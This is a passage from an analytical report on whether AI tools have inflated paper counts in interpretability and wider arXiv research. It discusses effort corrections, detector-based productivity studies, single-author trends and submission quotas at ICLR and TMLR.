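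Real effort may have grown less than 4.7-fold. Teams also use language models, and if a paper with several authors took 30% less work in 2026 than in 2024, effort on such papers grew only 3.3-fold. Authors can also list colleagues who contributed little as coauthors.

Effort could also have grown more than 4.7-fold. The correction counts no effort for solo papers, though newcomers spent months on some of them. If solo papers had taken as much work as the others and effort per paper had not changed, total effort would have grown 5.6-fold. It could have grown faster still if the new tools led teams to attempt longer, more ambitious projects.

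Arditi and colleagues believe much of the growth reflects the natural expansion of AI research and that AI tools probably also contributed a lot, but they do not try to separate the two. Their percentages show that the mix of papers changed. To estimate effort from paper counts, an analyst would need to ask a sample of authors from each year how many hours they worked.

The arXiv interpretability series grew 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. A similar correction, removing every paper flagged as machine-written, would reduce that growth to 4.1-fold if interpretability had the same shares of such papers that Elazar and Antoniak found with Pangram in computer-science papers other than reviews. This probably removes too much, because many flagged papers report real experiments.

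### Papers per researcher in other fields

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, excluding core AI research. They counted an author as adopting language models from the first abstract that a detector flagged for their use, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences).

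This probably overstates the effect of the tools. An author who posts more papers in a month has more chances of being flagged, so adoption would often seem to begin in a productive month. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts, an author with one paper has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and an author with five has a 23% chance. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their dates may depend on productivity and that they haven't established cause. Contaldi (2026) cites a critique that found the same rule produces an apparent increase even for placebo adoption dates.

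Contaldi looked for breaks in the trend of monthly arXiv submissions rather than using detectors of AI-written text. The first break, in mid-2022, came before ChatGPT and was due to AI research. Papers outside computer science kept growing at about 8% a year until November 2025. The second break came between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods. Submissions outside computer science have since run 17% above their earlier trend. Contaldi's single-author paper is an example of the practice it studies, since an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft.

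Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, also found faster growth in computer science after 2022, but associated it with language models. Contaldi's explanation is supported by a comparison group, because physicists and mathematicians had access to chat tools too. But computer scientists adopted the tools earliest, so slower growth in other fields does not rule out an effect in AI research.

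Mathematics had the largest increase in Contaldi's data. Excluding papers also listed under computer science, submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of the rise came from an increase in the number of distinct authors. About 15% came from a fall in the average number of authors per paper, from 2.33 to 2.09, and the rest came from authors writing more papers each. Counting authors instead of papers would therefore also show a steep rise, and some of the new authors may have been unable to produce a paper without an AI agent.

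arXiv's main AI categories had no such break in 2026, although the workshop's submissions more than doubled in the seven months to July. This is weak evidence that AI tools had little effect there. Those categories were already growing by more than 40% a year in artificial intelligence and in language, and arXiv's rule on surveys had begun to hold papers back a month before Contaldi's comparison period.

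The increase in solo papers extends well beyond interpretability. In *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, Alsudais (2026) found that the single-author share of arXiv papers fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The share rose in all eight of arXiv's subject areas. The workshop's share was slightly below arXiv's in 2024, but by 2026 it was well above arXiv's second-quarter figure of 14.1%.

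Alsudais does not attribute the reversal to AI, but *Return of the solo author* (2026) favours that explanation and dates the rebound to 2022. The rebound was largest among the least prolific authors, which would make sense if language models gave those authors help they had lacked. The workshop's repeat first authors are a different group, but they fit the finding in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) that first authors who post preprints more frequently also use more machine-written text.

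### Author quotas

Conferences and journals have responded by limiting how many papers each person can submit. Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, list six conferences that set such limits in 2025, including AAAI and CVPR, and report that the conferences rejected any excess papers in order of ID number.

For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, of which at most one may have no author qualified to review for the conference. The second limit affects paper counts more. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 submissions in 2026, but about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review, and about 40% of those came from people with several such papers. Applied in 2026, the one-paper limit could therefore have removed up to about 8% of submissions.

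The machine-learning journal TMLR uses a quota that depends on the number of co-authors. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposed the rule because a fixed limit charges each author as much for a paper with nine authors as for a solo paper. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* give each author enough budget for two solo papers a year, or nine papers with nine authors each. The cost to each author of a paper with *a* authors is

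*f*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + 1/2^*p* + 1/3^*p* + … + 1/*a*^*p*)

TMLR's two settings imply that *p* is about 0.54.

| Authors on each paper | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each author, from a budget of 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Papers allowed per year | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Reviewers and editors get twice the budget, and papers that TMLR rejects without review still use it up.

Shah warns that when *p* is below 1, authors can gain by adding names. In the model of credit he uses, the first author of a nine-author paper gets 35% of the credit. Being first author on nine such papers therefore brings 3.2 papers' worth of credit, compared with 2 for two solo papers. TMLR requires every listed author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, but an editor can't easily check this. A fall in solo papers at TMLR could therefore mean that authors are working together more or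 only that they are listing more names.

### Headcounts of interpretability researchers

A count of interpretability researchers would be a useful check on the paper counts, but no one appears to have published one. The closest available figure is attendance at the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, which Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put at over 600 in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. That is nearly two people for each of the 320 submissions. Attendance includes people from other fields who were already at the conference and leaves out researchers who did not travel, and one year's figure cannot show growth.

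An analyst could instead count how many different people publish interpretability papers each year. Different people who share a name are more likely to be counted as one person in a larger sample, so Contaldi also compared samples of equal size. He counted authors separately from papers per author, which shows whether growth comes from new people or from existing authors publishing more. Counting only people who published on the subject in at least two different years would exclude one-time authors, but it would also leave out newcomers in the latest year.

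### Whether the explainable-AI rise is a cleaner series

The rise in explainable AI papers from 2017 to 2020 came before ChatGPT, so machine-written papers cannot have inflated it. Solo papers did not drive arXiv's growth in those years either. According to Alsudais's figures, they rose by 11% from 2017 to 2020, while papers with several authors rose by 51%. The early explainable AI counts are therefore less likely to be distorted by such papers than any mechanistic interpretability series that runs into 2026, but this advantage does not extend to the growth of more than 50% from 2023 to 2024.

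ICLR's organisers point out that much of the growth in machine-learning papers predates capable AI tools. They note that institutions use publications to decide who gets jobs, tenure and grants, which gives researchers a reason to publish more. A fashionable label such as "explainable AI" could also make a paper easier to publish.

LIME and SHAP also saved labour in explainable AI research. Testing whether explanations help people takes much more effort than running either tool, and fewer than 1% of the papers that Suh and colleagues examined included such a test. The average effort behind an explainable-AI paper may therefore have fallen after 2017, even though people wrote the papers themselves.

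Nauta and colleagues' hand-checked count of conference papers is the best series for judging research effort. The conferences' reviewers had already filtered those papers. The count rose steadily and ends two years before ChatGPT's release.

The closest equivalent for mechanistic interpretability is Khanbayov and Kurban's count of papers accepted at five conferences from 2023 to 2025. Researchers had submitted all of these papers by mid-2025, before the agents that Contaldi links to the second break were available. NeurIPS reports that Pangram classified only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as machine-written. AI tools are therefore much less likely to explain the jump in 2025 than the workshop's growth in 2026, although chat assistants could have helped with the writing and coding.
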